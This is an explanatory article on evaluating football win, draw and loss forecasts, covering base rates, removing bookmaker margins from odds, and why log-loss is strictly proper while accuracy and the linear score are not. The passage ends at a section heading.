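# Log-loss and accuracy for scoring win, draw and loss forecasts in football

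## What a win, draw or loss forecast is and how football results are distributed

A football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. A forecast gives each outcome a probability, with the three probabilities summing to 1. Bookmakers publish such forecasts indirectly, through their odds. Statisticians have built models that produce them since at least the late 1960s, and in recent years people have also asked language models for them. The obvious measure for comparing forecasters is accuracy, the share of matches in which the outcome the forecaster thought most probable was the actual result. Log-loss uses the probabilities themselves. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual result, averaged over matches, and lower is better.

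### Forecast, pick and calibration

In the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge, machine-learning researchers had to submit forecasts for 206 matches before any of the matches kicked off. *The Open International Soccer Database for machine learning*, by the organisers Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues (2018), gives an example entry of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which means a 70% chance of a home win, 20% of a draw and 10% of an away win. Forecasts are conventionally written in this order, and "win" and "loss" always refer to the home side's result.

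The forecaster's pick is the outcome with the highest probability, here the home win. The pick would be the same if the forecast were 40%, 30% and 30%, which is a very different opinion about the match.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a home win, 30% of a draw and 20% of an away win in each of 100 matches, so the pick is always the home win. If 50 matches end in home wins, 30 in draws and 20 in away wins, accuracy is 50% and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that each outcome happened as often as its stated probability implied. If there are instead 65 home wins, 20 draws and 15 away wins, accuracy rises to 65%, but calibration is worse because the forecaster should have been more confident in the home sides. Some mismatch is normal. If the true probability of a home win is 50%, the number of home wins in 100 matches typically differs from 50 by about five, so 46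 or 54 would be no cause for concern, but 65 would be.

Forecast probabilities differ from match to match, so checking calibration requires grouping them. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and compare the probability attached to each bin with how often the event happened. For well-calibrated forecasts, events in the 60–80% bin should happen about 70% of the time.

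A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not very useful. If home sides in a league win 45% of the time, someone who gives every home side a 45% chance will be calibrated in the long run without distinguishing a title favourite from a relegation candidate. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, found a milder version of this in Italy's Serie A. On home wins, a statistical model of goals had a calibration slope of 0.995, where 1 is ideal, against 1.103 for the probabilities implied by betting odds. The odds still produced better forecasts in all seven test seasons because they separated likely winners from doubtful ones more sharply.

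### Ninety minutes

The result that counts is normally the score after 90 minutes plus stoppage time. Germany won the 2014 World Cup final with a goal in extra time, and Argentina won the 2022 final on penalties, but both matches count as draws under that rule. A forecaster who had given Germany 45% and the draw 30% would be scored on the 30%.

The second leg of a two-legged tie can go to extra time without being a draw after 90 minutes. If a team loses the first leg 1–0 and leads the second 1–0 after 90 minutes, the tie goes to extra time, but the second leg counts as a win for that team.

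Shelopugin and Sirotkin (2026), in *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide*, apply the 90-minute rule to about 1.2 million matches, treating extra time as a separate short game and a penalty shoot-out as a draw. Extra time followed only 0.75% of their club matches and 2.0% of their national-team matches, and ordinary league matches never have it. The results site they used includes extra-time goals in its final scores, and it listed the 90-minute score separately for only 6,491 of the 9,374 matches that went to extra time. But anyone who scores cup forecasts against final scores like these will unknowingly count some draws as wins.

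FIFA, football's world governing body, uses a different convention in its ranking, crediting the winner of a shoot-out with 0.75 of a win and the loser with 0.5. Two sets of forecast scores are comparable only if both treat shoot-outs the same way.

### How often each result happens

The base rates of a competition are its long-run shares of home wins, draws and away wins. The database behind the 2017 challenge, the largest openly documented one of its time, holds 216,743 league matches played in 52 leagues in 35 countries from March 2000 to March 2017. The home side won 45.42% of them, 27.11% were draws, and the away side won 27.47%. Home teams scored 1.48 goals on average and away teams 1.11. A forecaster who submitted these base rates for every match would have a log-loss of about 1.07, against 1.10 for one who gave each outcome a probability of one third.

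The distribution of results varies considerably between competitions. In Algeria's top division, home sides won 54% of matches and away sides won 16%, while in Japan's second division the figures were 40% and 33%. More than a third of Moroccan matches were draws, compared with 15% in New Zealand, though the New Zealand figure comes from only 722 matches. England's Premier League was close to the overall average, with 46.5% home wins, 25.7% draws and 27.9% away wins. Base rates should therefore come from the competition being forecast when it has enough matches.

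They should also be recent, because home advantage has shrunk. Shelopugin and Sirotkin measure it as the home side's average points minus the away side's, with three points for a win and one for a draw. In domestic leagues this gap was about 0.65 points a match in the early 2000s and 0.49 in 2018. It fell to 0.36 in the 2020 season, when the pandemic emptied most stadiums, and had recovered only to 0.39 by 2025. Since a draw gives both sides the same points, dividing the gap by three gives the difference between the percentages of matches won by home and away sides. That difference has fallen from about 22 percentage points to about 13. If draws make up 26% of matches, the current difference implies roughly 43.5% home wins and 30.5% away wins.

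Counts of results give similar percentages. *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (Winkelmann, Michels and Deutscher, 2025) reports 43.9% home wins, 26.4% draws and 29.7% away wins across the top divisions of England, Germany, Italy and Spain in 2023/24. In Serie A, Pitcan found that the share of home wins fell from 47.5% in the 2007 to 2013 seasons to 40.2% in the 2023 to 2026 seasons, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

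The trend in England is less clear. According to BBC Sport's *Crumbling fortresses*, home sides have won 45.7% of Premier League matches since the league began in 1992. They won 37.9% in 2020/21, mostly without crowds, then 48.4% in 2022/23 and 38.7% in 2024/25 up to February 2025. A year later, Sky Sports' *Home advantage is on the wane in the Premier League* put the figure for 2025/26 so far at 42%. A Premier League season has only 380 matches, so luck alone typically moves the home share two or three percentage points either way, and sometimes five. Some of this variation is therefore noise, and the latest season alone is a poor basis for a forecast. The long-term decline is real, though, as home sides won 65% of matches in the English top flight in 1895.

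The size of the change matters more to a forecaster than its causes, but crowds clearly account for only part of home advantage, which persisted in matches played without them. CIES Football Observatory's *What about the home advantage after the COVID-19 pandemic?* compared 63 leagues and found that home teams won 44.3% of matches from January 2015 to March 2020 and 42.2% behind closed doors.

Draws are less common in the Champions League than in domestic leagues. The draw rate there was about 20% over the four seasons before 2024/25, when a single table of 36 clubs replaced the groups of four. That season, only 18 of the 144 league-phase matches (12.5%) were draws. Winkelmann and colleagues suspect that the new format gives teams less reason to play for a draw. The number rose to 25 of 144 the following year, so the first season probably overstates the effect of the format. Higher scoring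 also makes draws less likely. Shelopugin and Sirotkin calculate that two equal teams who are each expected to score 1.1 goals will draw 29.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% if each is expected to score 1.6. Champions League matches have recently averaged well over three goals.

Most World Cup matches are on neutral ground because only the host nations play at home, so two unknown teams should typically get the same probability of winning. MacKay uses about 38% for each side to win and 24% for the draw. Applying league base rates to a World Cup would give the first-named team a home advantage that it doesn't have.

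| Competition | Home win | Draw | Away win | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 leagues, 2000–2017 | 45.4% | 27.1% | 27.5% | Dubitzky and colleagues |
| Serie A, 2007/08–2025/26 | 44.1% | 26.2% | 29.8% | Pitcan |
| Four top European leagues, 2023/24 | 43.9% | 26.4% | 29.7% | Winkelmann and colleagues |
| Premier League, 2025/26 to late February | 42% | 27% | 31% | Sky Sports |
| Champions League league phase, 2024/25 | 53.5% | 12.5% | 34.0% | Winkelmann and colleagues |
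| Champions League league phase, 2025/26 | 49.3% | 17.4% | 33.3% | Winkelmann and colleagues |
| World Cups (first-named side, draw, second-named side) | 38% | 24% | 38% | MacKay |

### From betting odds to a forecast

Researchers usually judge forecasting methods against betting odds, which contain far more information about a particular match than base rates do. The odds must first be converted to probabilities. Decimal odds are the amount a bookmaker pays back per unit staked on a winning bet, including the stake, so a winning bet of 1 at odds of 1.60 returns 1.60. If the bookmaker took no profit, the odds on an outcome would be 1 divided by its probability, so dividing 1 by the odds gives a first estimate of the probability.

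Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 1.60 on a home win, 4.00 on a draw and 5.50 on an away win. The inverses of these odds are 0.625, 0.250 and 0.182, which sum to 1.057. The probabilities of the three results must sum to 1, and the excess of 0.057 is the bookmaker's margin. A bettor who staked 0.625 on the home win, 0.250 on the draw and 0.182 on the away win would stake 1.057 in total and get back 1 whatever the result.

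The simplest way to remove the margin is to divide each inverse by their sum. That gives 59.1%, 23.7% and 17.2%, which add up to 100% and can be used as a market forecast. This proportional method assumes that the bookmaker takes the same cut from every outcome. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, note that this conflicts with the favourite-longshot bias, in which bettors tend to lose a smaller share of their money on favourites than on outsiders. If the bias is present, the proportional method gives outsiders too much probability and favourites too little.

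There are several corrections. The power method raises all three inverses to the same power, chosen so that the results sum to 1; here the power is about 1.062. Shin's method starts from a model in which a fraction z of the betting comes from insiders who know the result, and the bookmaker sets the odds to protect against them. If π is the inverse of the odds on an outcome and Π is the sum of the three inverses, the probability of that outcome is

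p = (√(z² + 4(1 − z)π²/Π) − z) / (2(1 − z)),

and a computer finds the z that makes the three probabilities sum to 1. For the invented match z is about 0.029, within the range that Pitcan found in Serie A, where the median was 0.017 and the maximum 0.061.

| Method | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse odds, margin included | 62.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| Proportional | 59.1% | 23.7% | 17.2% |
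| Shin | 60.2% | 23.2% | 16.5% |
| Power | 60.7% | 22.9% | 16.4% |

Researchers still disagree about which correction works best. Pitcan uses Shin's method, citing an earlier comparison that found it the best practical choice. Goto and colleagues tested the methods on 90,014 football matches priced by five bookmakers and doubt the reasoning behind Shin's. They argue that if insiders drove the margin, odds with smaller margins should be less accurate, but they found no significant link between margin and accuracy. Their own method lowers the inverse of each odds value by the same number of standard errors, and it beat the existing corrections for most of the bookmakers.

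For most purposes, the choice between the power and proportional figures hardly matters. If the power figures in the table were the true probabilities, a forecaster who submitted the proportional ones would average only about 0.0005 more log-loss per match. The difference matters when someone claims to have beaten the market by about that much.

The time at which odds are taken can matter too, because bookmakers open their prices days before a match and change them as bets and team news come in. Pitcan uses closing prices from Pinnacle, a bookmaker with low margins that accepts large bets, where he can because he regards them as the sharpest widely published forecast. A forecast made two days before kick-off is based on less information than those prices, so a fair comparison would use odds from the same moment.

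## Counting correct picks: what accuracy measures and what it misses

Accuracy is the average zero-one score, which gives a forecast 1 if its pick was the result and 0 if it wasn't. The only part of the forecast that affects the score is which of the three probabilities is largest.

Suppose one forecaster gives every match a 40% chance of a home win and 30% each for a draw and an away win, while another always gives 90%, 5% and 5%. Both always pick the home side, so both would have been right in 45.4% of the league matches that Dubitzky and colleagues collected.

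Their log-losses differ widely. The first forecaster's log-loss is 0.916 when the home side wins and 1.204 when it doesn't, which averages 0.454 × 0.916 + 0.546 × 1.204 = 1.073. The second's is only 0.105 on a home win but 2.996 on anything else, for an average of 1.683. Giving each outcome a probability of one third would produce a log-loss of 1.099 every time, so the second forecaster does much worse than that.

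Accuracy also depends on how ties are handled, which authors rarely explain. A forecast of one third for each outcome has no single pick. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, require the result to have a strictly higher probability than the other outcomes, so this forecast would score 0%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, split the point among the tied outcomes, which gives 33.3%. Pitcan reports 40.6% for it on 2,660 Serie A matches, the same as for a forecaster who submits base rates, so he evidently counts a tie as a home pick. The log-losses differ, at 1.0986 for the one-third forecast and 1.0846 for the base rates.

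Accuracy and scores that use all three probabilities can also rank serious models differently. *Modeling outcomes of soccer matches* (2018) reports both accuracy and the ranked probability score, which is lower for better forecasts. On the 206 test matches, a model labelled CS was right 51.9% of the time and one labelled LF 50.5%, a difference of three matches, but LF had the better ranked probability score, 0.2080 against 0.2128. On the validation matches, LF was better on both measures.

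### Proper, but not strictly proper

A score is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. The proof takes two lines, with q standing for the true probabilities:

1. A forecast that picks outcome k is right with probability q(k), so its expected score is q(k), whatever its three numbers are.
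2. Someone who states the true probabilities picks the outcome with the largest q(k), so no forecast has a higher expected score, but every forecast with the same pick has an equal one.

Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can't expect to score better by misreporting their probabilities. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) makes this point, "contrary to recent claims of impropriety in the blogosphere", while agreeing that the measure has serious limitations. Accuracy doesn't penalise careless probabilities as long as the favourites are right, whereas log-loss does because it is strictly proper.

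The second line of the proof also shows that picking a less likely outcome lowers expected accuracy by the difference between its true probability and the largest one. If the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are 37%, 28% and 35%, picking the away side lowers expected accuracy by two percentage points. When two competent forecasters pick different outcomes, it will mostly be in matches like this one, where the choice has little effect on expected accuracy. They may disagree much more about whether a strong favourite has a 55% or an 80% chance, but their accuracy will be the same because both pick the favourite.

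### A score that rewards exaggeration

The linear score scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual result, so a 60% forecast earns 0.6 when it comes true. Unlike accuracy, it uses the probabilities themselves, but it is improper.

Suppose the true probabilities of a home win, draw and away win are 50%, 30% and 20%. A forecaster who reports these probabilities expects to score 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38 points. Moving probability from the draw or the away win to the home win always raises the expected score, because that probability then earns points 50% of the time instead of 30% or 20%. The forecaster therefore maximizes the expected score by giving the home win a probability of 100%.

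| Forecast | Expected accuracy | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected log-loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (true) | 50% | 0.380 | 1.030 |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 50% | 0.350 | 1.060 |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 50% | 0.475 | 1.551 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 50% | 0.500 | infinite |

Whatever the true probabilities, some forecast that gives one result a probability of 100% is among the best when scored by accuracy, according to a lemma in *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017).

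Brehmer and Gneiting trace the linear score to machine learning, where for yes-or-no events it is called the "mean probability rate" or "mean absolute error". With three outcomes, the absolute gaps between forecast and result add up to twice the shortfall from a perfect linear score, so anyone who reports the mean absolute error of football probabilities is using the linear score. Squaring the gaps before adding them gives the Brier score, which is strictly proper.

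Brehmer and Gneiting also show how the linear score relates to accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, if each forecast is replaced by the exaggerated one that would score best on average if the original were true, the linear score becomes the zero-one score used to compute accuracy.

Prizes can similarly weaken the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper score provides. MacKay describes a forecaster who is second or third with a few matches of a tournament left and believes the probabilities for a match are 55%, 45% and 0%. If only the winner gets a prize, submitting 100%, 0% and 0% may give the forecaster a better chance of winning it. His remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance.

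### Why draws go unpicked

A draw is rarely the pick, because its probability must exceed that of either win and therefore be above one third. In an even match, the probabilities of a win, draw and loss may be near 36%, 28% and 36%, and any difference in strength puts the favourite further ahead.

A simple model of goals shows how rarely a draw is the most probable result. It treats each side's goals as an independent Poisson count, the standard distribution for events that happen at a steady average rate. For two equal sides, a draw is the most probable result only if each averages less than about 0.88 goals, or 1.76 between them, whereas league matches average 2.59 total goals.

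Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would pick very few draws, so a lack of draw picks is no sign of a bad model, though researchers often treat it as one. *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020) found that three of the four models it tested predicted none of the 75 draws in the test set, and says that statistical models and bookmakers are typically poor at predicting draws. *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) reports that none of the methods it compared exceeded 37% accuracy on draws, while its own reached 58% on wins and 68% on losses, and calls draws a standing challenge. Draws may well be hard to forecast, but these figures can't show it, because the best possible picks would also miss nearly all of them.

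A better check is to add up the draw probabilities and compare the total with the number of draws. Goto and colleagues did this for five bookmakers. Two standard regression models for turning odds into probabilities gave totals that did not differ significantly from the actual number of draws. Their own method gave too low a total. They suspect that it over-corrects for draws, which tend to be longshots but which bettors seem to overrate less than other longshots. This kind of error rarely changes which outcome is most probable, so it would barely affect accuracy.

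Besides getting the total right, a forecaster should know which matches are more likely to be drawn. Suppose half the close matches in a league are cautious, with true probabilities of 35% for a home win, 32% for a draw and 33% for an away win, and the other half are open, at 39%, 24% and 37%. One forecaster gives each type its true probabilities, and another gives every match the average of 37%, 28% and 35%. Both pick the home side every time and are right in 37% of matches, but the first has a log-loss about 0.004 lower.

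Accuracy gives little reward for skill at forecasting draws, and in practice that skill may not add much to forecasts anyway. Hvattum (2017), in *Ordinal versus nominal regression models*, shows that the ordered logit, a popular type of model, can't make full use of information about how likely a draw is. Replacing it with a model that can use this information fully made no substantial difference to predictive accuracy.

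Some methods instead pick too many draws, because they choose the outcome of the most probable scoreline. If the home side is expected to score 1.48 goals and the away side 1.11, the league averages, the same Poisson model makes 1–1 the most probable score, at 12.3%. But the probabilities of all the home-win scorelines add up to 45.7%, against 25.9% for the draws. *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026) reports that, over 150 Premier League matches, a single set of score probabilities gave 32.0% accuracy when the pick came from the most probable scoreline and 53.3% when the scorelines were first summed by outcome.

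Language models' predicted scorelines can also change without a matching change in their probabilities. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compares prompts that ask for the score first with prompts that ask for the probabilities first. Asking for the probabilities first produced four percentage points more draw scorelines, although the average draw probability was 0.2 points lower and there was no detectable difference in Brier score. Someone who counted only the predicted draws would have wrongly concluded that the draw probabilities had risen.

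*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models for a pick before each of the 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup. Each model picked between 8 and 14 draws, and 27 matches were drawn. A good picker should choose far fewer draws than occur, so these counts don't support the paper's description of the models as under-committing to draws. Always backing the bookmaker's favourite, which meant picking no draws, was right 64.4% of the time, against an average of 63.9% for the models.

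Accuracy on one outcome at a time is even easier to misread. Pitcan's 2018 study of Serie A, which he has since corrected, reported that its classifiers were right about whether a match was an away win between 45.9% and 72.9% of the time. Only 27.5% of the test matches were away wins, so a classifier that never predicted one would have been right 72.5% of the time.

### The ceiling on accuracy

A calibrated forecaster's picks come true as often as their probabilities imply, so the expected accuracy over a set of matches equals the average probability of the picks.

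Suppose a forecaster picks the most probable outcome in each of ten matches, and these picks have probabilities of 72%, 66%, 60%, 55%, 52%, 48%, 46%, 43%, 40% and 38%. The average is 52%, so the forecaster should expect 5.2 correct picks. If the probabilities are the true ones, nobody with the same information can expect more. Only better information could raise the expected number, by making some results more certain.

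The rule gives a quick test for overconfidence. The forecaster who says 90%, 5% and 5% before every match implies an accuracy of 90% but gets 45.4%. The one who says 40%, 30% and 30% implies 40%, which is too low.

In Pitcan's seven test seasons, the market's picks were right 54.8% of the time and his model's 53.4%, a difference of about 37 matches in 2,660. His 2018 study had reached 53.0%. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 points with nine more seasons of data and a much more careful method, and he concludes that it is close to its ceiling. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different test matches. His model also had no information about injuries or line-ups, and the market's lead suggests that the ceiling is probably somewhat higher for a forecaster who does.

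The highest achievable accuracy also depends on the fixtures. Favourites won more often at the 2026 World Cup than in Serie A, so picking the favourite was correct in 64.4% of World Cup matches. A forecaster with 60% accuracy at a World Cup may be worse than one with 54% in a league, so accuracies are comparable only when they come from the same matches.

### When accuracy is the right measure

If a game awards one point per correct pick, the players are trying to maximise accuracy, and there is no reason to score them on anything else. The same is true of any decision that depends only on the pick, provided that all mistakes are equally bad. Gneiting (2017) proves in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that choosing the most probable outcome is always the best decision under this condition, but that when some mistakes are worse than others, there are cases where another choice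 is better.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for confusing a win with a draw and 2 for confusing a home win with an away win. If the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win are 36%, 28% and 36%, choosing the home win has an expected penalty of 0.28 × 1 + 0.36 × 2 = 1.00. Choosing the draw has an expected penalty of only 0.72, so it is the best choice even though it is the least probable result. With these penalties, choosing a win minimises the expected penalty only if that side has at least a 50% chance of winning.

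Betting decisions don't depend on the pick either. At decimal odds of 4.00, a bet on the draw is profitable on average if the draw has more than a 25% chance, so forecasts of 20% and 30% lead to opposite decisions even if the home win is the pick in both. For yes-or-no events, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the zero-one score as one of a family of scores, each of which registers only whether a probability is above or below some threshold. Accuracy uses a threshold of 50%, while the bettor's threshold is 25% here and changes with the odds.

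People also defend accuracy by saying that the public understands it, and "right 55% of the time" does need less explanation than a log-loss of 0.962. But the figure means little without knowing what an easy strategy would have scored, which newspaper readers and researchers alike can misjudge. Pitcan's 2018 study compared its 53.0% accuracy with the 33% expected from random guessing, although always picking the home side would have been right in about 44% of Serie A matches.

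Ordinary players can also give probabilities. MacKay reports that the mathematics department at York has for years run tournaments for World Cups and European Championships in which everyone submits chances of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) recommends asking language models for the same three numbers and scoring them with proper rules. Organisers can publish accuracy alongside the result, as long as they base the ranking on the proper score.

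If only the picks were recorded, the probabilities behind them can't be recovered. Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that a bare pick, treated as a forecast of 100%, has a Brier score of 0 for each hit and 2 for each miss. Lower is better, and the market's picks in Pitcan's test seasons would average 0.904, compared with 0.572 for the market's actual probabilities and 0.667 for a forecast of one third for each outcome. Resin proposes asking for the pick together with its probability and splitting the remainder equally between the other two outcomes, so that "home win, 60%" becomes 60%, 20% and 20%. This asks little more of a pundit than the pick alone, and the resulting forecast can be evaluated with a proper score.

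## Computing log-loss and what the number means

If p₁ is the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual result of the first match, p₂ the same for the second, and so on up to match N, then

log-loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A result the forecaster gave a 100% chance adds nothing to the sum. A result given 50% adds 0.693, one given 10% adds 2.303 and one given 1% adds 4.605. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.693.

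### Five matches by hand

In the invented matches below, the favourite wins three times, one match is drawn, and an outsider with a 7% chance wins the last match away from home.

| Match | Home win | Draw | Away win | Result | Probability of the result | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 25% | 20% | Home win | 0.55 | 0.598 |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | Draw | 0.30 | 1.204 |
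| 3 | 25% | 27% | 48% | Away win | 0.48 | 0.734 |
| 4 | 70% | 19% | 11% | Home win | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| 5 | 78% | 15% | 7% | Away win | 0.07 | 2.659 |

The last column sums to 5.552, so the log-loss is 5.552 / 5 = 1.110. That is slightly worse than the 1.099 of a forecaster who always gives each outcome a probability of one third, even though three of the five picks were right. The surprise in match 5 accounts for almost half of the total, and the log-loss over the other four matches is 0.723.

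One surprise doesn't show that the 7% was wrong, because a 7% chance should happen about once in 14 matches. If the stated probabilities are the true ones, the expected log-loss for match 5 is 0.78 × 0.248 + 0.15 × 1.897 + 0.07 × 2.659 = 0.665. This is the Shannon entropy of the forecast, which measures how uncertain the match is. The average entropy of the five forecasts is 0.922, while their actual average log-loss is 1.110. Over five matches that gap could easily be chance, but a gap of that size over several hundred would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

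### Typical probabilities and bits

Raising e to the power of minus the log-loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the results. Here e^(−1.110) = 0.329, the fifth root of 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.70 × 0.07. A forecaster who gave 32.9% to every result that occurred would have the same log-loss. The ordinary average of the five probabilities, which is the improper linear score, is 0.42. The geometric mean is lower because a single small probability, here 0.07, greatly reduces the product.

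*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), a paper on teaching people to forecast, points out that the product is the probability the forecaster gave to all the actual results together, assuming the matches are independent.

For these five matches that probability is 0.0039, or 1 in 258. Any particular set of five results is improbable, so the figure is useful only for comparing forecasters. Suppose two of them finish a 380-match season with log-losses of 0.970 and 0.960. Their typical probabilities are 37.9% and 38.3%, but the second forecaster gave the season's results a joint probability about 45 times as high, since e^(380 × 0.01) ≈ 45. That ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds that the second forecaster is better, because neither knows the true probabilities and luck changes such leads from season to season.

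Log-losses can be summed across matches even when one match depends on another. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, by McCutcheon, gives the example of a knockout tournament with 64 entrants, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways, too many to assign a probability to each by hand. If a forecaster instead gives probabilities for each round once its pairings are known, the sum of the 63 log-losses equals the log-loss of the forecast for the whole tournament. Other proper scores can rank forecasters differently depending on whether they are applied match by match or to the joint outcome.

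Log-loss calculated with base-2 logarithms is measured in bits. Dividing a score that uses natural logarithms by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) uses the base-2 version under the name "ignorance score", and log-loss is also called the logarithmic score, the negative log-likelihood or the cross-entropy. McCutcheon explains the score in bits as the information that the forecaster gains from the result, so a better forecaster gains less on average. Someone who gave rain a 50% chance gains one bit whether or not it rains. Someone who gave it a 25% chance gains two bits if it rains and 0.415 if it stays dry.

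| Log-loss | In bits | Typical probability of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 1.298 | 40.7% |
| 0.960 | 1.385 | 38.3% |
| 1.000 | 1.443 | 36.8% |
| 1.050 | 1.515 | 35.0% |
| 1.099 (one third each) | 1.585 | 33.3% |

It is easy to confuse bits with nats. A respectable log-loss of 1.385 bits looks worse than the 1.099 nats scored by always giving each outcome a probability of one third, if the reader ignores the units. Signs vary as well: MacKay leaves out the minus, so higher scores are better. Readers can identify both the unit and the sign convention by looking up the one-third forecast's score in the same source.

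### Why the true probabilities score best

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the statistician I. J. Good with the logarithmic score, which the forecasting site Metaculus now uses for its tournaments. Good's 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, reprinted as Good (1992), offers a method for "encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates" and mentions a connection with information theory.

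The proof that it is strictly proper is short. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k and p(k) the forecast.

1. The forecast's expected log-loss is −Σ q(k) ln p(k), and that of the true probabilities is −Σ q(k) ln q(k). The first exceeds the second by D(q‖p) = Σ q(k) ln(q(k)/p(k)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
2. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Setting x = p(k)/q(k) gives −D(q‖p) = Σ q(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)) ≤ Σ (p(k) − q(k)) = 1 − 1 = 0.

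So D(q‖p) can't be negative, and it is zero only if p(k) = q(k) for every outcome. If some outcome has a true probability of zero, leaving it out of the sums gives the same conclusion.

In the earlier match, where the true probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence of the 40/30/30 forecast is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.030. This is the gap between the two expected log-losses.

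For small errors the divergence is roughly half the sum of (p(k) − q(k))²/q(k), so doubling an error roughly quadruples the penalty. If the true probabilities are 45%, 27% and 28%, a forecast of 50%, 25% and 25% adds about 0.005 to the expected log-loss per match. This is why competent forecasters tend to differ only in the third decimal place. Because of the division by q(k), the same error is penalised more when the outcome is unlikely. For yes-or-no forecasts, MacKay's formula weights a small squared error by 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 50% and 21 at 5%.

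Log-loss penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves this for two outcomes. If a favourite has an 80% chance of winning, forecasting 90% instead of 80% raises the average log-loss by 0.044, while forecasting 70% raises it by 0.026.

The economist Reinhard Selten disliked a related asymmetry. He argued that if one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, the penalty for believing the wrong one should be the same either way, whereas D(q‖p) and D(p‖q) generally differ. McCutcheon replies that Selten's axioms together lead to the Brier score, and that its equal penalties can become unequal when events are scored jointly. For example, one agent says 50% for an event whose chance is 25%, and another says 25% for an independent event whose chance is 50%. Their expected Brier penalties are equal. If each agent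 also states the other event's chance correctly and is scored on the two events jointly, the penalties are no longer equal. Under log-loss, the two agents' penalties differ from the start, but neither changes when the events are combined.

### Only the result's own probability counts

If the home side wins, forecasts of 60/25/15 and 60/15/25 both have a log-loss of 0.511, because the formula uses only the probability given to the actual result. A score with this property is called local. The forecaster still has reason to split the other 40% accurately, since the split determines the log-loss if the home side draws or loses.

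MacKay describes Leonard Savage's method for turning any smooth convex function into a proper score for yes-or-no events, so there are infinitely many proper scores. With three or more outcomes, though, log-loss is essentially the only proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the actual result. "Essentially" allows for multiplying the score by a positive constant or adding a term that depends only on the result, such as a bonus to every forecaster after a draw. Writers usually credit this theorem to Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), but McCutcheon credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who published a version in 1966.

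McCutcheon gives a short version of the argument. Suppose a local score charges f(x) when the result had probability x. The expected charge is

q₁f(p₁) + q₂f(p₂) + q₃f(1 − p₁ − p₂).

If the score is proper, the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities, so its slopes there must be zero. That requires q₁f′(q₁) = q₂f′(q₂) = q₃f′(q₃). The true probabilities could be any three positive numbers that sum to 1, so x × f′(x) must be the same for every x between 0 and 1. The only functions with that property are multiples of the logarithm plus a constant, and if a forecast of 100% that comes true scores zero, the constant is zero. McCutcheon also shows that the theorem holds without assuming that f has a slope.

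With two outcomes, the only requirement is x × f′(x) = (1 − x) × f′(1 − x), which many functions meet, including (1 − x)², the Brier score up to a factor of 2. Locality therefore doesn't favour either log-loss or the Brier score when the forecast is only whether the home side will win. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) states the condition and describes other proper scores that are possible if the penalty may depend on the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes.

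People disagree about whether locality is a virtue. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a match for which one person forecast 50/30/20 and another 55/45/0. The second forecast has the better log-loss, 0.60 to 0.69, because it gave the actual result a higher probability. The first has the better Brier score, but MacKay thinks it unfair to mark people on outcomes that didn't happen.

In a sharper example from McCutcheon, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die of unknown bias. Amy gives 70% to heads, 10% to tails followed by a six and 20% to tails followed by another number. Beatrice gives 70%, 15% and 15%. The coin lands heads. The two agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die, yet the Brier score puts Beatrice ahead. The example applies less well to football, because a home win and a draw are both possible results of the same ninety minutes, and Constantinou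 and Fenton argue that probability placed on the draw should earn credit when the home side wins.

### What goes into an average log-loss

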